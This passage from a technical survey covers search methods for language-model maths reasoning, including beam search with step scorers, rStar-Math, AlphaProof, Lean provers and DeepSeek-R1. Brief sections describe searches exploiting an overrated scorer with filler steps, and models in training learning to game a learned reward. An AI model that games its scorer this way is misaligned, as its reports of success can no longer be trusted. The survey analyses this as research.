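In their beam search with a budget of N, the generator writes N candidates at every step. The program keeps the N/M candidates with the best scores, and the generator continues each in M ways. With N = 16 and M = 4, for example, the program keeps four partial solutions and the generator continues each in four ways. This repeats for up to 40 rounds, and then the program picks an answer by adding up scores as above. The team tried M = 4 and M = √N, which keep 64 and 16 partial solutions respectively at the largest budget of 256.

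They also tested *lookahead*, in which the generator writes up to k further steps at temperature zero and the score at the end becomes the score of the original step. This resembles the rollouts in RAP, without the random exploration. It takes about k + 1 times as much compute, so with k = 3 a budget of 256 allows only 64 candidates.

At small budgets, beam search clearly beat best-of-n. Its lead shrank as the budget grew, and near 256 it often fell behind. Lookahead generally did worst for the same budget. The overall averages hide large differences between the groups:

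| Problems | Beam search with M = 4, compared with best-of-n |
|---|---|
| Groups 1 and 2 (easiest) | Got worse as the budget grew, while best-of-n did not |
| Groups 3 and 4 | Consistently better |
| Group 5 (hardest) | Neither made much progress |

Snell and colleagues then chose the best search method for each group and budget. This nearly matched the results of best-of-n while using a quarter of the budget, for example 16 solutions instead of 64. However, sorting the problems by difficulty took 2,048 samples per problem, eight times the largest search budget, and the comparison did not count these samples. The saving therefore depends on estimating difficulty with far less computation. The budget also counted only the generated solutions, not the scorer's computation.

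### How a search exploits its scorer

A step can score highly because it is good or because the scorer overrates it. Suppose a scorer overrates one wrong step in a hundred. The chance that at least one step is overrated is about 4% among 4 wrong candidates and 92% among 256. Best-of-n selects once, among finished solutions, while beam search selects at every step. Selecting overrated steps can lead to *over-optimisation*, in which scores keep rising while the share of correct answers stalls or falls.

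Snell and colleagues found that some searches filled the end of a solution with repetitive steps, while others cut the solution to one or two steps. One problem asked how many "daps" equal 42 "baps", given how each converts to a third unit. The model correctly reached 40, then wrote "And we're done!" more than once and added an empty step. The scorer gave these lines about 0.9. The filler did no harm there, but in other solutions it could take the place of useful steps.

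The scorer also gave low scores to good steps. In another problem, the model had to find the point on a line that is equally far from two given points. It sensibly proposed comparing the two distances, but this step scored 0.01. The step with the correct answer, (8, −2), scored only 0.36. A search would have dropped this solution if it had found a wrong one with middling scores.

Lightman and colleagues give an example of a wrong solution that their scorer accepted. In the problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball to hers, and the solver must find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. The solution correctly gives 5 × 6 = 30 possible outcomes, but it counts only five as favourable, one for each colour they could exchange, and arrives at 5/30 = 1/6. Bob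 has two balls of the colour Alice gave him, and returning either one works, so there are ten favourable outcomes and the answer is 1/3. This kind of error is hard for a scorer to catch because every sentence of the solution looks reasonable.

On easy problems, most candidates are right, so further selection mainly favors candidates the scorer overrates. On harder problems, correct steps are rare, and the benefit of finding more of them can outweigh the harm from the scorer's mistakes. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that a step scorer can be gamed because it is a learned model, whereas a program can check some properties of a step exactly (see "Tree search with exact checking: rStar-Math and AlphaProof").

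### Larger budgets and deeper trees

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured how the advantage of search changes with the number of finished solutions. They used coverage, for which one correct solution is enough. These are the results for DeepSeekMath 7B with a process reward model, as the coverage of beam search minus that of independent sampling, in percentage points:

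| Finished solutions | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +8.5 | +18.9 | +12.1 | +13.5 | +2.5 |
| 32 | −11.6 | −24.4 | −42.5 | −43.8 | −37.8 |

The search generated eight candidates at each step for every solution it kept, so it produced roughly eight times as much text as sampling. This extra text may account for its entire lead over sampling when only one solution was kept.

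The team also looked for the cause of the failures, using a similar scorer that estimates the chance of final success. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, the generator produced at least one workable partial solution at some step, but the search dropped all the workable ones. The team counted a partial solution as workable if any of several rollouts from it reached the correct answer. Some rollouts succeed by luck, so the true share is probably lower, but poor selection still looks like the main problem.

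These results seem to contradict Snell and colleagues, who found that search helped on fairly hard problems. The findings probably differ because the teams measured different things. Solutions from a beam search share their early steps, so they include fewer distinct approaches and score lower on coverage. Snell's team measured whether the final chosen answer was right, which search can improve even as it reduces variety. Their measure matters more to someone who has no exact checker.

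Even by that measure, *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) found that tree search did no better than best-of-n, despite using more computation. The test used Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and the scorer made for it on 23 mathematical reasoning problems. The scores predicted success poorly and became less reliable deeper in the solution. Best-of-n avoids part of this problem because it scores only complete solutions. An experiment with a simulated evaluator examines how accurate a step scorer must be ("The methods compared at equal cost").

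### Small models against much larger ones

Snell and colleagues also asked whether extra computation is better spent on search or on a larger model. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter and training token, and generating text takes about 2 per parameter and generated token. A model with M times the parameters multiplies both costs by M. For the same total, the small model can multiply its generation by

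M + 3(M − 1) / R

where R is the number of tokens the model will generate over its lifetime, divided by the number it was trained on. For M = 14, this gives:

| R | Generation the small model can afford |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 times |
| 0.79 | 63 times |
| 22 | 16 times |

A model that will answer few questions can therefore use a lot of computation on each one. The small model with extra computation generally beat a single answer from a model about 14 times its size on easy and medium problems, or when R was low, but the larger model usually did better on the hardest problems, or when R was high. A heavily used public model has a high R, so this result does not show that search can generally replace model size.

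*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that, with the best search settings, a 1-billion-parameter model beat a 405-billion-parameter one on MATH-500. A 7-billion-parameter model beat o1 and DeepSeek-R1, two leading reasoning models of the time, on both MATH-500 and AIME 2024. These parameter counts exclude the separate scorer, which also takes computation and contributes knowledge. The best settings varied with the generator, the scorer and the difficulty of the problem. The results show that a small model can often produce a correct solution that a separate scorer can then recognise, at least on problems of this kind.

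### Scorers that write out their checks

The scorers described so far return a number after each step, which adds little computation. A *generative verifier* writes an assessment of the step before its verdict, so it can redo a calculation or recount the balls in Bob's bag. This requires generating more text. With 16 candidates, eight steps each and 100 tokens per check, the verifier would write 12,800 tokens for one problem.

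Accuracy can be a misleading measure of such a verifier because most steps are correct. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) used 1,152 steps from PRM800K, of which 129 contained errors. A verifier that approved every step would be 89% accurate but would not help a search choose between steps.

New sources of labels may help with step scoring. *LeanPRM* (2026) bases its step labels on the Lean proof checker, so it can train a scorer for written proofs, which have no final answer to check rollouts against. It also describes RL Tango, which trains a generative verifier using only the correctness of final answers.

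Another approach uses no trained scorer. In *Beam Search as Test-Time Self-Distillation via Counterfactual Contexts*, Tan, Ji and colleagues (2026) compare how likely the model is to write a passage after a prompt that introduces excellent reasoning and after one that introduces wrong reasoning. The contrast is the log of the ratio between the two probabilities, summed over tokens, so a token with probability 0.6 after the first prompt and 0.3 after the second adds ln 2, or 0.69. The search combines this contrast with the ordinary probability of the text. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B scored 57.0% with beam search on ordinary probability alone, and 61.0% or 64.0% with the contrast added, depending on its weight. The main comparison did not include a trained step scorer, so it is unclear whether this method could replace one.

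### Running the tree search faster

Monte Carlo tree search is slow with a step scorer because each rollout depends on the results of earlier ones. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling*, run several rollouts at once and stop searches that are unlikely to succeed. To keep parallel rollouts apart, they change the selection rule to

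Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √Ñ(s) / (1 + Ñ(s, a))

where P is the model's probability for the step, c is a weight, and each Ñ counts finished visits plus those still running. Suppose c · P is 0.5, the state has 16 visits and one of its steps has 3. The bonus for that step is 0.5 × 4 / 4 = 0.50. Once another rollout starts on it, the bonus falls to 0.5 × 4.12 / 5 = 0.41, so the next rollout is more likely to try something else.

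The stopping rule works because a product or minimum of step scores can never rise as the solution gets longer. If the program accepts only solutions that score at least 0.3 and every open branch is below that, it can stop without losing an acceptable solution. This happened in only about 5% of cases on MATH-500, so another version ignores branches with a poor first step when deciding whether to stop. That version can stop too early, but it frees computation for other users' problems.

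With Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1 models, 99th-percentile latency fell by a factor of up to 2.83 compared with running one rollout at a time, with no loss of accuracy. Kim and colleagues assume that MCTS with a scorer is more accurate than best-of-n, but the test with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct contradicts this. Their method makes tree search more practical where it already works but does not make the scorer more accurate.

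### Step scorers and reasoning models

There is little evidence that step scorers still improve a search when the generator is a reasoning model. Lightman's, Snell's and Yu's teams all experimented with models that write fairly short, direct solutions. A reasoning model often retracts a step. If a chain is scored by its lowest-scoring step, a retracted step that scores 0.05 limits the whole chain to at most 0.05, even when the final answer is right. Labels from rollouts can allow for later corrections, but each rollout is then a long chain of thought, so the labels take a lot of compute to produce.

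DeepSeek tried step scorers without success while developing R1 ("Search written out in one chain: Stream of Search, o1 and DeepSeek-R1"). Wang and colleagues saw a drop below a majority vote after reinforcement learning, which is consistent with DeepSeek's experience, although their generator was a much weaker model from 2023. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty made a broader comparison in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025). They tested eight open models with 7 to 235 billion parameters, including reasoning models, and found that no single way of using extra computation was always best.

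Using a step scorer to choose among finished answers remains more plausible than using it during the search, because it can then evaluate the completed argument instead of an idea the model may still abandon. Even for this use there are alternatives, such as agreement among different models, which *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports can outperform process reward models. MATH-500 can no longer show whether step scoring helps the strongest models, because they solve nearly all of its problems in one attempt. A useful test would need harder problems and a scorer trained on the reasoning model's own reasoning chains.

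## Tree search with exact checking: rStar-Math and AlphaProof

A learned step scorer makes mistakes, and a long search tends to find steps that the scorer overrates. A program that checks work exactly does not have this weakness, although it may be able to check only part of the work. Microsoft's rStar-Math and Google DeepMind's AlphaProof both combined such a program with tree search and trained their models on what the search found. rStar-Math runs code and compares final answers, while AlphaProof checks complete proofs.

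rStar-Math and AlphaProof both follow AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Its neural network guides a tree search, the search finds better moves than the network would pick alone, and the network trains on those moves before the next round. Wei and colleagues describe two earlier systems that applied this loop to language models. TS-LLM (Feng and colleagues, 2023) used trained value and reward models to guide the tree search, then trained the language model on the results. ReST-MCTS* (2024) scored each partial solution with a trained model and kept the best reasoning chains as training data.

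### Reasoning steps with runnable code

In *rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the model writes each step as a plain-language comment followed by Python code. The program runs this code together with the code from the earlier steps and discards the new step if the code fails.

Passing this test shows only that the code runs. Suppose a shirt costs $40 after a 20% discount and the problem asks for the original price. The line `price = 40 * 1.2` runs and gives 48, but the right answer is 40 / 0.8 = 50. During training, comparing the final answer with the known one catches this error. On a new problem, there is no known answer to compare with, so rStar-Math relies on a learned scorer.

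To produce training data, rStar-Math usually runs 16 rollouts of Monte Carlo tree search on each problem, with eight candidates for each step. A rollout scores +1 if its final answer is right and −1 if it is wrong, and a step's value is the average score of the rollouts that pass through it. If eight rollouts pass through a step, and six end in a right answer and two in a wrong one, the step's value is (6 − 2) / 8 = 0.5.

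These values are noisy. Guan and colleagues argue that they can separate good steps from bad ones but cannot rank several good steps precisely. They therefore trained the scorer on pairs. From the candidates that continue the same partial solution, they took the two with the highest values, which had to lead to a right answer, and the two with the lowest, which had to lead to a wrong one. This makes four pairs of a better and a worse step. The loss for one pair is

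−log σ(r₊ − r₋), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

and r₊ and r₋ are the scores of the better and the worse step. If the scorer gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the loss is 0.44. If it gives them the other way round, the loss is 1.04. Training only pushes the two scores apart, so the scorer never has to reproduce a doubtful value such as 0.5. A scorer that learned to predict the values directly did slightly worse in the same search, with 88.2% on MATH against 89.4%.

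### Four rounds of self-improvement

The team collected 747,000 problems with known answers. In each round, they ran the search on these problems and trained the generator on the two correct solutions per problem with the highest average values. Training always started from the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B rather than the previous round's model. From the third round on, the new scorer also guided the search.

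| Round | Generator during the search | Training problems solved | Olympiad-level problems solved | New model on MATH, one answer | New model on MATH, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DeepSeek-Coder-V2, 236B | 60.2% | 21.0% | 69.6% | 75.2% |
| 2 | 7B model from round 1 | 66.6% | 56.0% | 73.6% | 86.6% |
| 3 | 7B model from round 2 | 77.9% | 62.2% | 75.8% | 87.0% |
| 4 | 7B model from round 3 | 90.3% | 80.6% | 78.4% | 89.4% |

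Part of the jump in round 4 came from extra computation, since the program gave unsolved problems another 64 and, if necessary, 128 rollouts. The team stopped there because the remaining problems were mostly faulty. Of 20 they checked by hand, 19 had a wrong reference answer.

Guan and colleagues are only partly right that their method works "without distillation from superior models", meaning that the small model did not learn by copying a stronger one. A model more than thirty times as large generated the first round's solutions, and GPT-4 wrote some of the problems. But copying the first round's solutions would not explain why the small model beat the large one after round 4, even without search, scoring 78.4% against 75.3% on MATH and 26.7% against 13.3% on AIME 2024.

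### What training added and what search added

| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH | AIME 2024 | Olympiad Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, one answer | 58.8% | 0.0% | 21.8% |
| After four rounds, one answer | 78.4% | 26.7% | 47.1% |
| With search, 8 solutions (16 on AIME) | 89.4% | 50.0% | 65.3% |
| With search, 64 solutions | 90.0% | 53.3% | 65.6% |
| OpenAI o1-mini, for comparison | 90.0% | 56.7% | 65.3% |

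With the smaller search, training the generator accounts for 19.6 of the 30.6 points gained on MATH, and search accounts for the other 11.0. On AIME the split is about even. However, the base model is a weak starting point because it had no training in following instructions. Qwen's own instruction-tuned version scored 82.6% on MATH with one answer, higher than the rStar-Math model without search, but only 6.0% on AIME.

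The gain from search also depends on training the scorer. When Guan and colleagues kept the round 1 generator but used the round 4 scorer, accuracy with search rose from 75.2% to 87.0% on MATH and from 10.0% to 43.3% on AIME. Replacing the generator as well added just 2.4 and 6.7 points. The scorer was the bottleneck here, unlike in Tree of Thoughts, where it was the generator.

It is less clear how much the tree itself contributes. Best-of-n with a scorer for whole solutions reached 82.6% on MATH and 26.7% on AIME, well below the tree search, but that comparison changes both the scorer and the search method. Best-of-n with the new step scorer would have been a fairer test, especially since tree search did no better than best-of-n in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search*, which used a related Qwen model.

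The search used a lot of computation for such a small model. It generated an average of 5,453 tokens per solution on MATH and 15,693 on AIME, so 64 solutions to an AIME problem took about a million tokens. OpenAI had already reported that o1 scored 74.4% on AIME 2024 with one answer per problem, and 83.3% with a vote over 64 answers.

### A two-step proof in Lean

A proof has no final answer to compare, so the checker has to examine the argument itself. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, and a small program at its core checks every step. The state consists of the known facts and the *goals*, which are the claims still to prove. A *tactic* is a command that changes the goals, and the proof is complete when no goals are left.

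Here is a small theorem. If a and b are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), a + b = 10 and a = 4, then b = 6 and a < b:

```
theorem small (a b : ℕ) (h₁ : a + b = 10) (h₂ : a = 4) :
    b = 6 ∧ a < b := by
  constructor
  all_goals omega
```

The tactic `constructor` splits the "and" into two goals. `omega`, which handles simple arithmetic with whole numbers, then tries to prove both. The table compares this proof with an attempt to prove the false claim that b = 7:

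| After this step | Goals left, true claim | Goals left, false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Start | b = 6 ∧ a < b | b = 7 ∧ a < b |
| `constructor` | b = 6 and, separately, a < b | b = 7 and, separately, a < b |
| `all_goals omega` | None | b = 7, with an error |

A language model might accept the sentence "since a is 4, b is 7, which is greater than 4" because half of it is right and it reads well. Lean rejects the false claim regardless of how it reads. The chance f of accepting a wrong proof is zero, provided that the final check also rejects added assumptions and `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. A search can then try millions of steps without accepting a wrong one.

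In the middle row, Lean accepts `constructor` in both columns and reports two open goals each time, with no sign that the false claim is a dead end. A search therefore still needs a learned estimate of which unfinished proofs deserve more work.

Lean also cannot check whether the formal statement is the intended one. Suppose someone mistypes the assumption a = 4 as a = 14. No natural number b satisfies 14 + b = 10, so the assumptions contradict each other, and anything follows from a contradiction. The same two tactics still work, and Lean correctly accepts the proof, even though it proves nothing about the original problem.

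### How AlphaProof searches and trains

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (July 2024) announced AlphaProof, and the team published the system's methods in *Nature* in November 2025. AlphaProof treats proving as a game in which tactics are the moves. As *alphaproof and the imo* explains, a trained network predicts how successful a move will be, and a Monte Carlo tree search uses those predictions to look further ahead. In AlphaZero's terms, the *policy* suggests moves and the *value* estimates how well a position will turn out.

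A proof differs from most puzzles because one tactic can leave several goals, and all of them need a proof. *AlphaProof Paper*, a reader's notes on a blog post by co-author Julian Schrittwieser, describes the solution. AlphaProof adds a special node for each split and passes back the value of the hardest goal. In simplified form:

value of a state = max over its tactics
value of a tactic = min over the goals it leaves

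Suppose one tactic leaves two goals with values of 0.9 and 0.2, and another leaves a single goal with a value of 0.5. The first tactic is worth only 0.2, the value of its harder goal, so the search chooses the second. If the search averaged the values, the first tactic would score 0.55 and be chosen, even though the proof would probably fail at the harder goal.

People have written few proofs in Lean, so AlphaProof had little text to learn from. The team trained a version of Google's Gemini to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. Nature Asia (2025) reports that the resulting training data contained 80 million formal statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove statements like these for weeks, and each proof it found became training data. Even a mistranslated statement is useful, because Lean can still check a proof or disproof of it.

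AlphaProof continued training during the contest. For a hard problem, it generated variations, tried to prove them and learned from the proofs until it could solve the original. A variation might cover only a special case. Unlike a longer search with a fixed model, this method uses computation to adapt the policy and value to the problem.

### The 2024 Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets six problems worth seven points each. In 2024, AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest of the year, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system, solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal.

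The systems solved one problem within minutes but needed up to three days for the others, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours each. These figures are elapsed times and don't measure total computation.

People also translated the problems into Lean by hand. Some problems required finding an answer, such as every function with a certain property, and Lean can check a proposed answer but does not generate one. According to a passage from the *Nature* article posted in a forum thread by Wieser (2025), *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, the team had Gemini 1.5 Pro generate hundreds of candidate answers. The candidates included the correct answer for every problem that needed one.

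### Aristotle and Seed-Prover

A year later, two companies reached gold-medal scores with formal proofs at the 2025 IMO, using different methods. *Aristotle* (2025), by the company Harmonic, describes a tactic-by-tactic search that uses a model of more than 200 billion parameters as both policy and value function. The search treats states that differ only superficially as the same, which turns the tree into a graph and avoids the duplicate work that Sharon found in Tree of Thoughts. It picks the most promising tactic and then works on the hardest of the resulting goals. It can also try to disprove a goal, so that it abandons false ones early.

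In Aristotle, a language model first writes an informal proof and breaks it into *lemmas*, smaller results that lead to the theorem. The search then tries to prove each lemma, and the model revises the list, keeping those it proved. Like AlphaProof, Aristotle retrains on its own attempts while it works. It solved five of the six problems after people translated the statements by hand.

One of Aristotle's informal proofs failed to distinguish a sequence that decreases at some point from one that decreases forever. Aristotle fixed the error while translating the proof into Lean. A reader could easily have missed it because the proof used "decreasing" for both.

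ByteDance's Seed-Prover also uses lemmas, but it writes a whole proof, reads Lean's error messages and revises until Lean accepts the proof. *Aristotle* notes that systems of both kinds had taken turns leading the benchmarks over the previous two years. ByteDance trained a later version, Seed-Prover 1.5, to use Lean as a tool. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam, a university competition. AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12. Numina-Lean-Agent gives a general coding agent access to Lean and a search tool for existing theorems.

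### From searching tactics to repairing proofs

As of late 2026, most of the strongest published provers write long stretches of proof and repair them instead of searching tactic by tactic. The best evidence comes from *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), which tested a simple loop around general-purpose models. The model edits a Lean file and receives the errors and open goals after every edit. If the checker rejects a submitted proof, the model receives a summary of what worked and what failed, then continues from the same file. No program outside the model selects which branch to extend.

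With GPT-5.6 Sol, h1 solved all six problems of the 2026 IMO for about $8 each. With GPT-5.5, it solved 670 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection of problems from past Putnam competitions, and it solved the last two with extra attempts. *Eureka* (2026), a public proving service, also solved 670 with an open-weight model that had no special training for the task. On 100 research conjectures with known solutions, AlphaProof had solved 50, and h1 with GPT-5.6 Sol solved 78. But AlphaProof uses a much older model, so this gap is weak evidence about the search method.

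A fairer comparison is with AlphaProof Nexus, a 2026 system that runs several provers in parallel to develop proof sketches and can call on AlphaProof. *Eureka* notes that an agent in that study resolved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and that a basic write-and-check loop solved the same nine, though at a higher cost on the hardest. Moalla and colleagues then gave h1 the same Gemini 3.1 Pro model. On five of the problems, single attempts with h1 succeeded 82.5% of the time at $121 per success, compared with 76% at $317 for the full Nexus system. But Nexus also solved a sixth problem, Erdős 125, which h1 failed to solve in 16 attempts. The test compares whole systems, so it does not show what AlphaProof's tactic search contributed.

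Rewriting a whole proof after every error is also a poor substitute for search. AxProverBase, another simple loop, rewrites proofs this way and solved 18 of 100 Putnam problems with Gemini 3 Flash and a $20 limit. With the same model and limit, h1 solved 69. h1's small edits keep the parts that work, much as a tree search keeps a good partial solution. The written summaries also raised the score of DeepSeek V4 Flash on PutnamBench from 554 to 598, a clearer benefit than reflections had in Language Agent Tree Search.

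The models in these loops still explore different approaches. In h1, one successful attempt went through 1,123 rounds of summaries, and the model could drop an approach and start another at any time. The model makes this choice in the text it generates, whereas the older provers used a selection formula.

Better provers have also exposed wrong statements. Mathematicians proved the Poincaré conjecture long ago, but h1, while working on open conjectures, found a short disproof of a formal version that lacked a hypothesis. Aristotle found four false exercises in a textbook by Terence Tao. These errors made the statements false, so a disproof revealed them. An error like a = 14 is harder to notice because the proof still succeeds. Larger projects, in which teams of agents formalise long proofs ("Parallel branches in frontier models"), also need many new definitions, and each one has to match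 what mathematicians mean by it.

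## Search written out in one chain: Stream of Search, o1 and DeepSeek-R1

The newest proof systems let the model abandon one approach and start another within the text it generates. Reasoning models do this in a single chain of thought. No outside program stores states or chooses branches, so the chain has to include a record of what the model has tried and where it continues.

### A search flattened into text

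Any tree search becomes ordinary text if a program lists its moves in the order it makes them. Here is an invented trace for the puzzle with 2, 5 and 7, in which the first branch fails:

```
Numbers: 2, 5, 7. Target: 24.
Try 2 × 7 = 14. Left: 5, 14.
Try 14 + 5 = 19. Not 24.
Try 14 − 5 = 9. Not 24.
Go back to 2, 5, 7.
Try 5 + 7 = 12. Left: 2, 12.
Try 12 × 2 = 24. Target reached.
```

The failed branch stays in the text. The line "Go back to 2, 5, 7" repeats the earlier state, so the model can continue from those numbers instead of from 5 and 14. One model now proposes the sums, compares them with the target and picks the next state.

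Keeping failed branches in the chain takes more computation, because the model relates each new token to all the earlier ones, a step called attention. A chain of 4,000 tokens has about 8 million pairs of tokens to relate, while ten separate chains of 400 tokens have about 0.8 million in total. Attention is only part of the computation, but its share grows with the length of the chain.

### Training on wrong turns

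In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on traces like this one. They tested it on Countdown, a version of the Game of 24 in which the target varies. Each puzzle had four numbers and a target between 10 and 100. They used four numbers because a trace with five could run to 60,000 tokens, and their model could handle only 4,096.

Twelve conventional search programs generated the training text. Each combined either depth-first search or a beam search that kept one to five states with one of two rules for ranking states. One rule measures how far the sum of the remaining numbers is from the target, and the other measures how far that sum is from the nearest factor of the target. In the puzzle above, the state 5, 14 has the sum 19 and the state 2, 12 has the sum 14. The first rule ranks 5, 14 higher because 19 is 5 away from 24, while 14 is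 10 away. The second ranks 2, 12 higher because 14 is only 2 away from 12, a factor of 24.

Both rules are crude, and only about 57% of the 500,000 traces reached the target. The team trained one model with 250 million parameters on all the traces, including the failures, and a second on just the correct solution to every puzzle, without any wrong turns. The model trained on search traces solved 51.27% of new puzzles, while the model trained on solutions solved 25.73%, even though the first had seen only about 285,000 correct solutions and the second had seen 500,000.

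A trace counted as correct if a valid solution appeared anywhere in it, so the search model could test many candidates per puzzle while the other model had only one attempt. The result shows that a model can learn to search in text, but not that searching is the best use of the computation.

Gandhi and colleagues then had the search model generate new traces for the training puzzles and trained it on the correct ones. Three rounds of this raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points. A reinforcement learning method that rewarded correct and short traces raised it by about 6.

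The improved models solved about 36% of 10,000 training puzzles on which the original search had failed, though another of the 12 programs might have solved many of those. The models also solved about 4% of 10,000 puzzles that none of the programs could solve, so they had gone slightly beyond the programs that generated their training data. A follow-up, *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024), inserts steps of the correct solution into the model's own failed traces, so that the model learns to reach the solution from the kind of mistakes it makes.

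### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 and disclosed little about how it worked. According to *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), the company said it had trained o1 by reinforcement learning to solve problems with a chain of thought. Users received the final answer and the number of tokens in the chain, but not the chain itself. *Evaluation of OpenAI o1* (2024) reports that, according to OpenAI, performance improved both with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking.

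This left open whether o1 ran an explicit tree search, and several groups guessed that search was part of the method. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) proposed four components for reproducing o1, including search to produce training data. *O1 Replication Journey* (2024) built reasoning trees for problems from the MATH benchmark and turned them into long chains that kept the wrong branches and backtracking, much like the Countdown traces.

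### Rewards for correct answers: DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a model could learn to write such chains without example searches. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models. For the first, R1-Zero, the team took a base model with 671 billion parameters and gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic. A program compared each final answer with the known answer, or ran the model's code on tests. The reward depended on that result and on whether the model had put its reasoning and answer in the required format, but not on the content of the reasoning.

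The training algorithm, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), samples 16 responses to each question and compares their rewards:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / standard deviation of the rewards

Here rᵢ is the reward of response i. Training makes the tokens of a response more likely if its *advantage* Aᵢ is positive and less likely if Aᵢ is negative. Suppose 4 of the 16 responses are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right response gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model has no difference in reward to learn from.

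Every step in a response shares the same advantage, so the algorithm cannot single out a useful "wait, let me check". But if responses with such checks succeed more often, checking becomes more common. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps, and its responses grew much longer. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. In one example, the model squared both sides of an equation twice, reached a fourth-degree polynomial, then wrote "Wait, wait" and went back to the original equation.

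The DeepSeek-R1 paper describes a sudden rise in the model's use of the word "wait" after step 8,000 as a sign that it had discovered a new way of reasoning. But at step 8,200 the team doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens, and accuracy and response length both jumped. The higher limit may explain part of the change.

The base model had probably also seen similar text. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the base model's training data included many reasoning traces, along with web pages containing answers from OpenAI's models. To test whether this mattered, the team trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a model released before o1, in the same way. It reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. Reinforcement learning can thus improve reasoning without examples from o1, although web text from before o1 also contains many examples of people correcting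 themselves.

A model's habits before reinforcement learning seem to affect how much it improves. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) examined four habits: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the goal. In the puzzle above, working backwards means noticing that 24 is 2 × 12 and looking for a way to make 12. Models that already showed these habits improved more under reinforcement learning. A small amount of training on examples of the habits enabled large gains in models that had lacked them, which is better evidence that the habits contribute to the gains than the correlation alone.

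R1-Zero's chains were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To train R1, the team started with thousands of examples in a conversational style, added a reward for staying in one language, and alternated reinforcement learning with training on selected responses. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, only slightly more than R1-Zero, so most of the gain in mathematics came from the rewards for correct answers.

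### Why DeepSeek dropped step scorers and tree search

DeepSeek had also tried process reward models and Monte Carlo tree search, and it published why it dropped them. The team found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step was correct. Automatic labels were not reliable enough, and human labelling would not scale. A model trained against a learned scorer also learns to exploit it, so the scorer needs retraining. The scorer could still help rank finished answers or guide a search, but its benefit during large-scale reinforcement learning did not justify the computation.

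For the tree search, the team had the model mark its steps with tags and used a trained value model to guide every step of the search. They then trained both models on the solutions the search found, as in AlphaZero. But text can continue in far more ways than a chess position, and when the team capped the number of continuations per state, the search could get stuck on mediocre solutions. They also found it difficult to improve the value model from one round to the next.

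*DeepSeek-R1* gives no scores for these early attempts and says that their failure does not show that the methods cannot work. It also suggests that tree search could complement R1 when the model answers questions. In the same month, rStar-Math successfully trained a 7-billion-parameter model on solutions from tree search, but its code-based steps and pairwise scorer avoided some of the difficulties DeepSeek met. DeepSeek needed a method for a model about a hundred times as large and for problems that do not always divide into such clear steps.

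### Tree search inside reinforcement learning

Later work has used tree search during training, partly because the tree makes it possible to credit individual steps. As with rollout labels, a step gets a higher value the more often it leads to right answers, so training can favour it without a separate step scorer.

The obstacle is the amount of computation required. *Long Live The Balance* (2026) notes that most early versions needed very large trees. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes three methods that branch only where the model is uncertain about the next token. TreeRL uses the tree to derive rewards for steps. TreePO reuses stored computation for text that branches share, which reduces the computation needed to generate responses by up to 43%. BFS-PO encourages concise reasoning by giving each new branch the shortest correct solution found so far. The same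 paper calls the whole approach "a largely open research area" as of June 2026.

In *DeepSearch*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) continued training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. They ran tree search only on problems that the model solved in fewer than a quarter of its attempts. A correct answer was worth +1 and a wrong one −1, and steps nearer the answer received more of that value. If the answer came at step 10, step 8 received 0.8 of the value and step 2 received 0.2. When the search found no correct answer, they trained the model on the wrong path in which it was most confident.

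Their search also differs from standard MCTS in how it picks the next state. Instead of starting at the root each time, the program compares all the unexpanded states in the tree and extends the one with the best score. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Further training of the same model | GPU hours | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 61.70% |
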